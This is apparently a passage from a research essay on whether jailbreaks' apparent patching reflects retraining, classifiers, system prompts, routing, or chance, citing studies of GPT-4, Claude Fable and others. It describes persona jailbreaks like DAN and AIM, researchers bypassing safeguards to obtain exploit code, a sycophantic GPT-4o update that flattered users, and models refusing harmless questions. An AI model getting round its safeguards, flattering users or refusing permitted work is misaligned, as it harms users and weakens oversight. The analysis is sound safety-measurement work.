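Chen and colleagues found evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. In March it followed 99.5% of requests to give an answer in a particular format, and in June 0.5%. Those figures exaggerate the change, because the June snapshot often gave the right answer but added a capital letter. Persona prompts combine many instructions, so a better comparison is how GPT-4 handled two instructions at once. It followed individual simple text-editing instructions about as well in June as in March,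 but its performance on one pair dropped by 24%.

Poorer instruction following doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions when asked directly. Chen and colleagues suggested that a stronger safety layer was the cause. GPT-4 had also become reluctant to answer harmless questions from opinion surveys, and its response rate fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. This suggests a broad shift towards declining questions, which may also explain why AIM worked less often. Testing harmless questions inside the AIM prompt, or a new persona that OpenAI had never seen, would have helped to separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did neither.

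The persona jailbreak AIM mostly stopped working on GPT-4 between the March and June snapshots, and DAN, another persona jailbreak, mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 between the June and November snapshots. Forum users who tried only these jailbreaks would have reported much the same change in both models. But when the questions were asked without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered at the same rate in both snapshots, while GPT-4 became less willing to answer.

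### Tests of models from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have run a fixed set of community jailbreaks, plain questions and benign probes on successive snapshots of a 2025 or 2026 model, as Shen and colleagues did with earlier models. The closest recent studies compare different models from the same developer, and usually lack one or more of those controls.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests. Five models from different developers judged the replies, and he counted an attack as successful only if at least four agreed. The two types of attack he ran against all three models succeeded 5.76% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on the later Fable 5, and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest. If Fable 5.1 really is easier to break than Fable 5, a variant of a patched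 jailbreak might work on it for that reason, and its success would not show how narrow the earlier patch was.

That comparison is flawed because Franco changed the model that generated the attacks before he tested Fable 5.1. The attacks also produced new prompts as they ran, so the three models did not face the same jailbreaks. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 partly because it replied less often. Under the stronger of the two attacks, Opus 4.8 responded to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56%. Among attempts that got a response, the attack's success rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5.

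Franco used six fixed templates, including a DAN-style role play, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Together they succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. He doesn't give a separate rate for the DAN-style template, but even if it had produced all of those successes, its rate would be only about 1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Old persona jailbreaks of this type therefore seem to almost never work on either model. The results can't show whether the models recognise the style or resist jailbreaks more generally, because Franco ran no benign probes and had no earlier version on which the template still worked.

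*JailMeter* (2026) covers a longer series, with 11 published jailbreak methods run on 12 Llama and GPT models arranged by release date. The methods generally succeed less often on the newer models, most clearly within a single model family. *JailMeter* attributes this to better safety training. But a developer could also have seen the older methods before releasing the newer models, and narrow patches against those methods would produce the same trend.

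Some recent comparisons can't detect a change because the success rate is already too low. FAR.AI's automated attacks produced no jailbreak that worked on most requests in a field for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the same result for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Either developer might have made large improvements between versions without affecting that measure.

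*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does include plain questions. Averaged over the systems it covers, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark's method has changed between releases, so these results can't simply be compared with those of earlier editions. Its developers also expect that companies may increasingly set their systems to refuse prompts with the features of known jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 seems to have behaved this way in November 2023. Such a system would score better on the benchmark even if it were no better at resisting unfamiliar jailbreaks, and a count of unsafe responses would not include the harmless questions it had started to refuse.

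## Can an outsider tell retraining from a filter, a new system prompt or a different model?

Shen and colleagues could tell that GPT-3.5 had begun to block old jailbreaks, but not whether OpenAI had changed the model's weights or added a filter. Outsiders have the same difficulty with current chatbots. A developer can stop a jailbreak without retraining the model by changing a classifier or the system prompt, sending the request to another model, or restricting the user's account. Some of these changes leave visible traces, so an outsider can sometimes tell that a filter blocked a prompt. To show that retraining stopped it, however, an outsider would have to rule out every other explanation, which is close to impossible.

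### One model under two names

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. A jailbreak that asks for help with a cyberattack could therefore fail on Fable 5.1 and work on Mythos 5.1 on the same day. A user who saw both results might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had trained Fable 5.1 to resist the prompt.

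The safeguards make a large difference in cybersecurity. With them switched off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials that started from known flaws in an older version of Firefox. Anthropic published no such figure for Fable 5.1. Its classifiers consistently flagged requests in the cyber tests, and on most interfaces a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on these tasks. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

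Even the name "Mythos 5.1" doesn't always refer to the same configuration. The system card's summary says it has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, while a later passage says it has none. In one audit of the models' behaviour, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with every classifier except those for cybersecurity, and Fable 5.1 with all of them. Mythos 5.1 helped with forbidden cyberattacks slightly more, which Anthropic attributed to the missing classifiers. The two models had the same weights, so this was close to a controlled comparison. However, only Fable 5.1 could hand blocked requests to another model, so the audit didn't isolate the effect of the classifiers.

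### What each change looks like from outside

An input classifier can refuse a request before the model writes anything, and it may return the same fixed text whatever the request was. Neither an immediate refusal nor a stock phrase proves that a classifier was responsible, because refusal training can also teach a model to respond that way. Anthropic's API gives outsiders better evidence. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who use Fable 5, explains that a classifier's refusal comes back with a special marker and usually a category, such as cyber or biology. A refusal without the marker presumably came from the model itself.

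A marked refusal shows that a classifier blocked the request, but not whether the model would have refused anyway. The jailbreak may not have caused the block. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

A filter can also depend on the model it protects. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguard has two stages. First, a probe on the model's internal activity flags traffic that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then checks the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic can adjust the probe without retraining Claude, but what the probe can detect depends on what Claude has learned.

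An output classifier may cut an answer off partway, but so can a lost connection or a length limit, and a model can also start to comply and then change course. On Anthropic's API, a user who receives the text as the model writes it will see the part that came before the block. A user who has set up a fallback model and waits for the complete response will see only the fallback model's answer, because the API discards the partial one. Anthropic notes that this looks like a refusal that came before any output. Two people who trigger the same classifier with the same jailbreak could therefore describe it differently on a forum.

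A change to the system prompt often shows up as a difference between the app and the API, because programmers can use the API without the app's instructions. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and the earlier Fable 5 in both settings on plain harmful requests, with its production classifiers turned off. Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.33% of the requests through the API with no system prompt, and to 0.47% on claude.ai. The figures for Fable 5 were 3.06% and 0.46%. An outsider comparing the two releases would therefore find the newer one less safe through the API but almost unchanged on claude.ai.

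Those requests contained no jailbreaks, but Anthropic's reviewers also found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The claude.ai system prompt partly corrected this. A persona jailbreak could therefore fail in the app but work through the API, even though both use the same weights.

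Editing a system prompt can directly change a model's answers. For example, Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt that describes events in June and July 2026, after the model's training data ends, and states that Claude knows about them only from that notice. Anthropic says it publishes its system prompts, so readers can look for an edit around the date when a jailbreak stopped working, but they have to trust that the published text is the one in use. A difference between the app and the API doesn't prove that the prompt was edited, because the app may also use different classifiers or a different model snapshot.

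When a developer routes a request to another model, the answer may change in style, speed or quality, and the service may announce the switch. In Anthropic's apps, when a message to Fable 5 or 5.1 triggers a classifier, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic currently uses Opus 5 for flagged biology and chemistry requests and Opus 4.8 for flagged offensive cybersecurity requests. It also switches models automatically for users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A user who posts that Fable refused a jailbreak may therefore be describing a refusal by Opus, which has its own safeguards. The app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so any variants the user tries in the meantime also test Opus.

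Programmers can miss the switch more easily. When they turn on automatic fallback, the API may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. According to Anthropic, those responses lack the marker that normally shows where one model took over from another. They do name the model that answered, but a programmer has to check that field to notice. This can affect formal tests as well as forum posts, because testing software from UK AISI, the government institute behind the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, supports fallback. A score listed under Fable 5 can therefore include answers from Opus 4.8.

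A provider can also misroute requests by accident. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a 2025 post-mortem in which Anthropic described routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests, with no change to the API. In their own small test, they entered 25 coding prompts by hand through the website for seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. They suspected a silent change to the infrastructure, but with so few runs, chance could have produced the same result. They acknowledge that new weights, new safety policies, changes in the serving system and ordinary randomness can all look alike from outside.

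Account limits show up when a prompt fails for one user and works for another. Anthropic said in a 2025 report on its safeguards that it let some users access models without its real-time classifiers' restrictions. But two users can also get different results by chance, or because an update has reached only one of them. According to Anthropic's help page, a change to Fable's biology classifier took effect on the company's own apps and API on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms "to follow". In the meantime, a biology jailbreak could have failed in Anthropic's app and worked through Amazon.

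Outsiders can rule retraining out more reliably than they can confirm it. If a snapshot's weights are fixed and a jailbreak that used to work on it now fails repeatedly, something other than retraining must be responsible. When a jailbreak fails on a new snapshot, the developer may have retrained the model, but it may also have shipped a new classifier and a new system prompt in the same release. Both inferences depend on knowing which snapshot produced the response.

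### What developers disclose about versions

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can tell what kind of change a developer has made. A silent update changes a deployed system's behaviour without the developer publicly tying the change to a named version and date. It can involve the weights, classifiers, system prompts or routing. The study covered nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covered seven hosts, which serve models to customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

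One person scored each company on 29 questions, including ones about version names, changelogs, safety evaluations and the retirement of old models. Yes-or-no questions were worth one point and some others up to three, for a maximum of 37. The hosts had four separate questions. The researchers set the scoring rules in advance and gave credit only for what an outsider could find in public documents, terms of service or ordinary API responses. They recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence, and used archived web pages from up to a year earlier when current ones had changed or lacked detail. If every company scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

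| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that pins one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| The dated snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
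| A way to verify that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

The average score was 16.4 points, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog but mostly use it to record new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models.

The result that most limits what patch histories can show is that none of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot of the model it is running. Most people who post jailbreaks type them into an app, so a post that a jailbreak "got patched on Tuesday" can't be matched to a version of the model, even if the user recorded the exact time.

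Using the API helps, but the user still has to trust the company about what it serves. Anthropic came closest to a full record because it names a fixed snapshot in its safety evaluations, though some of the results come from other internal versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 uses the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers a snapshot dated 7 August 2025, and OpenAI doesn't explain how they correspond. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those evaluated, even when an API response includes the snapshot's name.

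The model behind an alias can change many times while the name stays the same. DeepSeek has offered the name deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024, and over nineteen months it pointed to ten documented releases. A user who jailbroke deepseek-chat and failed with the same prompt about three months later probably tested two different models. An outsider can check this for deepseek-chat because DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes.

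A model with the same name can behave differently on different hosts. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure OpenAI filters content by default, which OpenAI's own API doesn't do in the same way. A jailbreak could therefore fail on Azure and work through OpenAI's API, even if both run the same GPT-5 model. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can affect its answers. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts that disclosed the precision for each model.

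Replicate shows that stronger guarantees are possible. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the files, and keeps old versions available. A tester who records the hash can later confirm that the deployment is identical bit for bit. None of the nine developers offered anything equivalent for its own models.

A second researcher checked whether the evidence supported the study's scores but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. That matters more for the middle counts than for the zeros, which the researchers actively tried to disprove. The study measured only what companies disclose, so it doesn't show how often they make silent updates or whether any company used one to stop a jailbreak.

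Outsiders who want to run their own tests also face a legal obstacle, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it. Even when a test shows that a closed model behaves differently under the same name, Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that they can't tell directly whether the model or the system around it changed. They propose that developers log every change to system prompts, classifiers and routing within a fixed period. Readers of a patch history could then check whether anything changed in the week a jailbreak stopped working, though not whether that change was the cause.

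### When the developer reveals where the fix was

Anthropic has described in unusual detail where it made one fix. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government placed export controls on the model. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality, and restored it on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms the suspension and the return. The public couldn't use any jailbreak on Fable 5 during the suspension, whatever the model had learned.

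Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the patch as a new classifier, which the company trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic described no change to Fable 5's weights.

A variant of Amazon's technique that worked in July would therefore have mainly tested the new classifier, not Claude's refusal training. The classifier was also trained, and it too could have learned little beyond the reported cases. Anthropic tried to prevent this in Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers by altering its examples to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about and adding attacks from automated testers. Whether that works for classifiers might not show whether it would work for refusal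 training.

The announcement doesn't show how broadly the July patch works. The 99% figure covers the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives neither the number of attempts nor a result for reworded versions. The extra false alarms suggest that the classifier responded to more than exact copies, but a filter can block many harmless requests and still miss an unfamiliar jailbreak.

A patch can seem to stop working when the developer has only changed what it permits. The classifiers on Fable 5.1, released in September, allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers often blocked. Someone who retried part of Amazon's technique on the new model might get an answer and report that the jailbreak was working again, when Anthropic may simply have decided to permit the request. The same issue came up in Anthropic's outside testing, where one firm reported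 11 possible breaks and Anthropic dismissed one because the model had only found and fixed a vulnerability, which the company's policy allowed.

Anthropic is describing its own system. It says that US government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but that doesn't independently confirm where every change was made. Still, a statement that gives the layer, the date and the technique is far better evidence than a refusal seen by a forum user.

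### Whether the difference matters to users

Someone who cares only about the product's safety can reasonably ignore the distinction, because if a chatbot refuses to help with an attack, potential victims are equally protected whether the refusal came from a filter or from the model's training. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan put 200 harmful or dual-use questions to Fable 5.1 and obtained useful information on only two, both of them dual-use. For someone deciding whether the public should have access to Fable 5.1, that result is more relevant than a test of the bare model. Anthropic treats safety training as one layer of protection, alongside classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

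But the narrow reading is a claim about training alone, and the behaviour of the whole product can mislead people about the training. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for Amazon customers, warns that the model's refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models, and describes its blocking classifiers. The higher rates don't by themselves show that Anthropic trained the model to be more cautious. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt or production classifiers, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests, and it gave harmful responses slightly more often than Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5. The two results are compatible because the tests covered a wider range of topics than the classifiers do.

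Users also have good reason to dislike a long run of narrow patches, since each one leaves room for the next variant. Their complaint is about how the company maintains its product, and it would hold even if every patch had been a classifier update and the company had never tried to fix the problem through refusal training.

The model's training still matters to users wherever the other layers are missing. Fable's classifiers cover only certain subjects, and a company building on the API may not include safety instructions in its system prompt. Anthropic's child-safety tests used long conversations and left out the production classifiers. In these tests, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout every conversation on claude.ai, and throughout 84% of conversations through the API with no system prompt.

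## Would the jailbreak have stopped working without any patch?

A jailbreak that fails on a new version of a chatbot might have failed even if the developer had done nothing to block it. The new version usually differs from the old one in many ways, and chance affects whether a prompt works on a given model or a given try.

### Many changes in one release

Developers rarely release one change at a time. A new version may have a different base model (the model after its first and largest round of training), a new policy on what to refuse, and further training in following instructions and reasoning. Any of these could stop a persona jailbreak, so when they are released together, an outsider can't attribute the jailbreak's failure to one of them.

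In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Each involved new post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

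OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI didn't catch the problem in automated tests or a small user trial, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI knew what it had changed and had tested the parts separately, but still didn't foresee the combined effect. So even a developer may struggle to say which part of a release stopped a jailbreak.

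The account concerns sycophancy and reports no jailbreak results, so it does not show whether a more agreeable model was easier to talk into playing a character. It shows only that combined changes can unintentionally alter a model's behaviour. Refusals could change in the same way.

The week of the update would also have confused anyone keeping a patch history. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, without announcing it. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tried the same jailbreak every day could have been using the old model, then the new model, then the new model with a different system prompt, and then the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. If the jailbreak had stopped working on Friday and started working again by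 Wednesday, forum users might well have posted that OpenAI had patched it and that their latest rewording had got around the patch.

### Refusals that change from one try to the next

A jailbreak can also fail on a model that hasn't changed. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models, two from 2024 and two from 2025, on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. An AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label.

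The labels changed more often at higher temperatures. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next word, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests got mixed labels over five tries. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label on a single reply matched the majority label over all 20 replies 92.5% of the time.

Those figures overstate how often a model switches between refusing and complying. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some of the remaining mixed labels arose because the judge occasionally labeled identical replies differently. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm passed Larsen's threshold for instability. None of the requests contained a jailbreak. Requests of several sentences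 were somewhat less stable than shorter ones, which might mean that responses to long persona prompts vary more, but Larsen presents the length analysis as exploratory.

More recent models are also inconsistent. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the share of test items that a model both refused at least once and answered at least once: 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reply counted only if two judges from different developers agreed on it, which removes some of the noise from judging. The number of items differed between models, so the figures don't make a fair ranking.

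Setting the temperature to 0, so that a model always picks the likeliest word, doesn't make its replies fully repeatable. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of replies were identical across repeated runs at this setting, and that the verdict on whether the model had refused flipped in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Computers process several prompts together, and a different grouping changes the order in which they add numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences that can change one word, and the rest of the reply then changes too. The flips nearly cancelled out, so averages over many prompts barely moved, but a patch history follows one prompt at a time and has no such average to rely on.

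In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked commercial chatbot models to score a pseudoscientific statement about human genetics. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round of testing and 3 of 20 in another, a difference that chance could easily produce. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, refused in none of 20. If GPT-5.2 Chat had kept its predecessor's overall refusal rate of 9 in 40, the chance of no refusals in 20 runs would have been about 0.6%, so the new release probably did behave differently. A user who asked each model once would most likely have got an answer from both and noticed no change. If a new release refuses less, as this one seems to have, a jailbreak that had failed could start working again with no rewording.

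One refusal is poor evidence that a jailbreak has stopped working. If the prompt works 60% of the time, the first attempt after an update has a 40% chance of failing. To rule out a success rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, a tester would need 29 refusals in a row. Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers from an old model by resending unchanged requests, and they suggest that safety training may make such answers rarer without eliminating them. They leave open whether some of their successes were incoherent replies that the judge misclassified as harmful. But if they are right, "stopped working" usually means that a jailbreak works less often than before.

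### The same training with a different seed

Suppose a developer trained a second model on the same data, gave it the same safety training, and released it as an update. Some jailbreaks might stop working even though no one had patched them, because training involves chance. A number called the seed sets the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much this matters. They took base models with one billion parameters, built from 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a collection of text and the choices about how to filter and mix it. Each recipe had three base models, which differed only in their pretraining seed. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models.

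Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. An AI judge, WildGuard, marked each reply as a refusal or not, and a prompt's success rate was the share of coherent replies that weren't refusals. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the success rates across prompts, correcting for the noise in 20 replies. A correlation of 1 would mean that prompts that worked better on one model also worked better on the other, in exact proportion.

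| What differs between the two models | Correlation | Prompts that work at least 90% of the time on one model and also do on the other | Prompts that work at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.0004% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.2% |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.4% |

Two copies of one base model had almost the same weaknesses. A new pretraining run on the same data changed those weaknesses noticeably, and using different data as well changed them only a little more. This pattern held in all 25 data recipes.

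The top of the ranking was especially unstable. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a new run. Users of an identically trained successor would often find that the leading jailbreak was no longer the most successful, and could easily mistake that for a patch.

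Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed. The models they built from the repeats correlated at 0.844 with each other and with those from the original run, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds. Small differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic were enough to give a model different weaknesses.

Chance matters more when a tester uses only one question. Some of the prompts came from HarmBench, a public test set, and each of these put one of 300 harmful requests inside one of the 91 templates. The researchers removed the average effect of each template and each request, leaving only how well each template suited each request. This remainder correlated at 0.946 between models that shared a base model and at 0.421 between models from different pretraining runs. A forum user who always tests DAN with the same forbidden question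 is testing one such pairing, which might fail on a new model while DAN still works with other questions.

In the same experiment, the top jailbreak on one model often ranked lower on another model trained on the same data, but it seldom stopped working. The tenth of prompts that worked best on the first model succeeded only about 7% less often on the second. As the table shows, only about one prompt in 500 went from nearly always working to nearly never working.

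Averaged over all the jailbreaks, the success rates of two models trained on the same data would typically differ even less, by about 5 percentage points. On GPT-3.5 in 2023, the average success rate of 55 jailbreaks fell from 67% to 10%, a drop more than ten times as large. A different training run can't explain that unless chance plays a far bigger part in larger models.

### When the safety data changes

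No developer would release an update that only reshuffled the safety training, so the correlation of 0.984 is an upper limit for real updates built on the same base model. Chang and colleagues came closer to a real update by replacing 110,800 safety examples, about an eighth of the data in the first stage of post-training, with an equal number from other public collections. They kept the number of examples in which a model refuses a harmful request the same, and changed nothing else.

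Models built from the same base model but with different safety data correlated at only 0.558 in which jailbreaks worked on them. Changing the safety data therefore made more difference than repeating all of pretraining. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they now limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models that receive the same post-training.

The effect depended heavily on the type of prompt. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, which are closer to what people post on forums, the correlation was 0.821, slightly higher than between two pretraining runs with the same safety data. On prompts from WildJailbreak, another public collection, it was 0.390. The researchers think this difference may be because the original safety data included WildJailbreak's training examples and the replacement did not. If so, the examples in the safety data strongly influenced which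 related prompts worked but had little influence on which human-written ones did.

The average success rate also fell by about half, from 49% to 25%, although the researchers had expected it to rise. A different seed can't cause a drop that large. The new safety data did, even though the researchers hadn't chosen it to stop particular prompts, so a collapse alone doesn't prove that a developer targeted known jailbreaks. GPT-3.5's refusal to do harmless sums inside old jailbreaks is better evidence of a targeted safeguard than the collapse itself.

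These results come from very small models and an unreliable judge, WildGuard, which often missed refusals. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers lowered their estimate of the average success rate across the 150 models from 53% to 28%. The main pattern held when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models themselves. Models that shared a base model still resembled each other more closely than models that didn't.

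The gap between shared and separate pretraining runs also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but nobody has tested for it in a model close to the size of a commercial chatbot. The experiment requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data, and according to Chang and colleagues, other researchers needed about 15,000 GPU-hours for each run of a model with seven billion parameters. Current flagship models also refuse most old jailbreaks nearly every time, so a new seed could change little in the results.

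The experiment does suggest a way to detect a silent change of model. The pattern of successes over 3,211 prompts was always enough to identify which of the 75 base models a chatbot came from, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time. An outsider could record such a pattern and check later whether it had changed. But after the safety data was swapped, the full set identified the right base model for all 12 models tested only by thin margins, and 50 prompts did so just 14% of the time. So an outsider with a short list of prompts couldn't tell from a changed pattern whether the developer had replaced the base model or only retrained it.

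### Why a posted jailbreak tends to do worse next time

People share the jailbreaks that worked for them. Some of those prompts are strong, but others worked by luck, which doesn't carry over to the next test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Things chosen for an extreme result tend to be closer to average when someone measures them again.

An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the true success rates of jailbreaks have an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20 on both an old model and its successor, and that the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.81. The average and standard deviation are made up, but the correlation comes from the experiment with different pretraining runs. The developer patches nothing, and a user tries one prompt five times on the old model and succeeds every time. The prompt's expected success rate on the successor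 can be calculated in five steps.

1. The true rates have a variance of 0.20², or 0.04.
2. Luck adds to the spread of the observed scores. For a single try the average variance due to luck is 0.30 × 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.17, and averaging over five tries reduces it to 0.034.
3. Real differences between prompts therefore make up 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.034), or 54%, of the variance in scores.
4. The prompt scored 1.00, which is 0.70 above average. The best estimate of its real advantage is 54% of that, or 0.38, so its true rate on the old model is probably about 0.68.
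5. About 81% of that advantage carries over to the successor, which leaves 0.31. The expected success rate there is 0.30 + 0.31, or about 61%.

(The calculation assumes that the best estimates lie on a straight line. Step 4 is exact if the true rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for proportions.)

The prompt's success rate appears to have dropped from 100% to 61%. Of those 39 points, 32 come from luck in the original five tries, and the measured rate would have fallen by about that much if the user had kept testing the old model. Only about 7 points come from the change of model. If the user tries the prompt once on the successor, there is a 39% chance of a refusal, and the user may then post that the developer has patched it.

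The size of the effect depends on how much testing came before the post. This table uses the same made-up values.

| Result on the old model | Expected true rate on the old model | Expected rate on the unpatched successor |
|---|---|---|
| Worked 1 time out of 1 | 43% | 41% |
| Worked 5 times out of 5 | 68% | 61% |
| Worked 20 times out of 20 | 88% | 77% |

A prompt that someone shares after a single success would fail on the next try more often than not, on either the old model or the new one. Repeated tests on the new model are much more informative. If success rates on the new model also follow a beta distribution, a prompt that worked five times out of five on the old model would fail five times out of five on the new one only about 3% of the time.

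Regression to the mean also applies to prompts that failed. A prompt that failed all five tries on the old model would have an expected success rate of 14% on that model and 17% on its successor, so some jailbreaks that users had given up on will seem to start working again. A new variant's early score is also partly luck, so its lead over the old prompt will usually shrink with more testing.

But regression to the mean only moves a prompt's success rate towards the average. In the example, an unpatched jailbreak that did well on the old model should still succeed more than 30% of the time on the new one, and the average over all jailbreaks shouldn't fall. When success rates drop sharply across a large set of jailbreaks, as they did for both popular and less common ones on GPT-3.5, regression can explain only a small part of the drop.

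Testers can remove most of the effect by choosing prompts based on one set of tries and measuring them on another. To compare the best tenth of prompts across models, Chang and colleagues picked them using half of a model's replies and scored that model on the other half. If the developer still offers the old snapshot, a forum user could do something similar by running the prompt on it several more times before trying the new one.

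## Was the published jailbreak in the training data?

Even if repeated tests confirm that a jailbreak has stopped working on a new model, and neither chance nor an unrelated change can explain it, the refusal may reveal little about other jailbreaks. If the developer trained the model to refuse that exact prompt, we would expect a refusal whether or not the training had any wider effect. Refusal of a prompt that the developer never used in training is much better evidence of general robustness. Readers therefore need to know which prompts the developer trained on to judge a patch history, but developers seldom disclose this.

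*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lists the methods developers used to make ten models safe. Xu, Hu and colleagues found no disclosed method for GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen3-235B. For the other eight, the survey only names techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and these names don't reveal the prompts used in training.

Small developers sometimes disclose more. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) describe a jailbreak filter they built at a Brazilian software company. They trained one version on a public collection of real persona jailbreaks, with a minimum quota of DAN-style examples. So at least one developer trains on the kind of jailbreaks people post on forums.

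A jailbreak can also reach a developer without being posted anywhere, because every user who tries one in a chatbot sends it to the company. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and those ratings are of little use without the answers they apply to, so the update presumably used some conversations too.

### What it means for a model to have seen a jailbreak

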